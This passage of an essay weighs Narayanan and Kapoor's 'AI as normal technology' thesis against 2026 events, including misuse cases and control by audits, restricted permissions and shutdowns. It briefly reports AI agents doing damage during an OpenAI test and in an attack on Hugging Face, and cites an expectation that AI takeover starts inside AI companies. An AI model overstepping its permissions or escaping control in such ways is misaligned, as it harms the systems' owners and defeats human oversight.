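Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this way of seeing AI is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and under human control. They considered superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. Both also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so they accept that AI can do harm but dispute what kind of harm to expect and how to prevent it.

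Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use those products are different things, and each has its own pace.
2. The last is slow, because organisations, laws and habits have to change, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous.
3. Nobody will give an AI control of anything important until it has proved reliable on less important work.
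4. People will therefore find most faults while the stakes are low, and can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, restricted permissions and emergency shutdowns.

On this view, the paperclip machine would never get control of factories, because a system that took instructions so literally would fail at small jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers could prevent misuse by making a model refuse, since the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on its purpose. They preferred to strengthen defences at the point of attack, such as email systems that catch fraudulent messages. They recommended resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, over attempts to keep AI in a few hands.

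Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. The biological cases show how badly a model judges purpose. The Yemeni rocket failed in the physical world. Most recorded misuse was theft, spying and extortion, which are old crimes with known defences. Even the Hugging Face attack depended on ordinary security failures, including passwords left exposed on the internet. Stricter isolation of the agents would probably have prevented it.

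The speed of adoption is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. By February 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues noted that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that individual use, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, is different from reorganizing a hospital around AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they also told readers not to treat one disappointing model as proof of their thesis, and by the same standard one impressive model does not refute it.

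*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it is not an argument against the thesis, and people also have reasons to want the opposite view to be true.

Events have weakened the third step of their reasoning most. OpenAI's agents did their damage while still in a test, the stage at which developers are supposed to find faults safely, and Hugging Face had never given them control of anything. A cautious hospital or power company can refuse to adopt AI, but this doesn't protect it from agents that someone else is running.

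Slow adoption in the rest of the economy would also matter less if AI companies quickly handed over their own work to AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that within a year or two one generation of AI might build the next without people. No regulator or hesitant customer prevents this, and Cotra expects a takeover to begin inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weakest for the few companies that build the most capable models, because the people deciding how much to trust an agent there are also in the greatest hurry.
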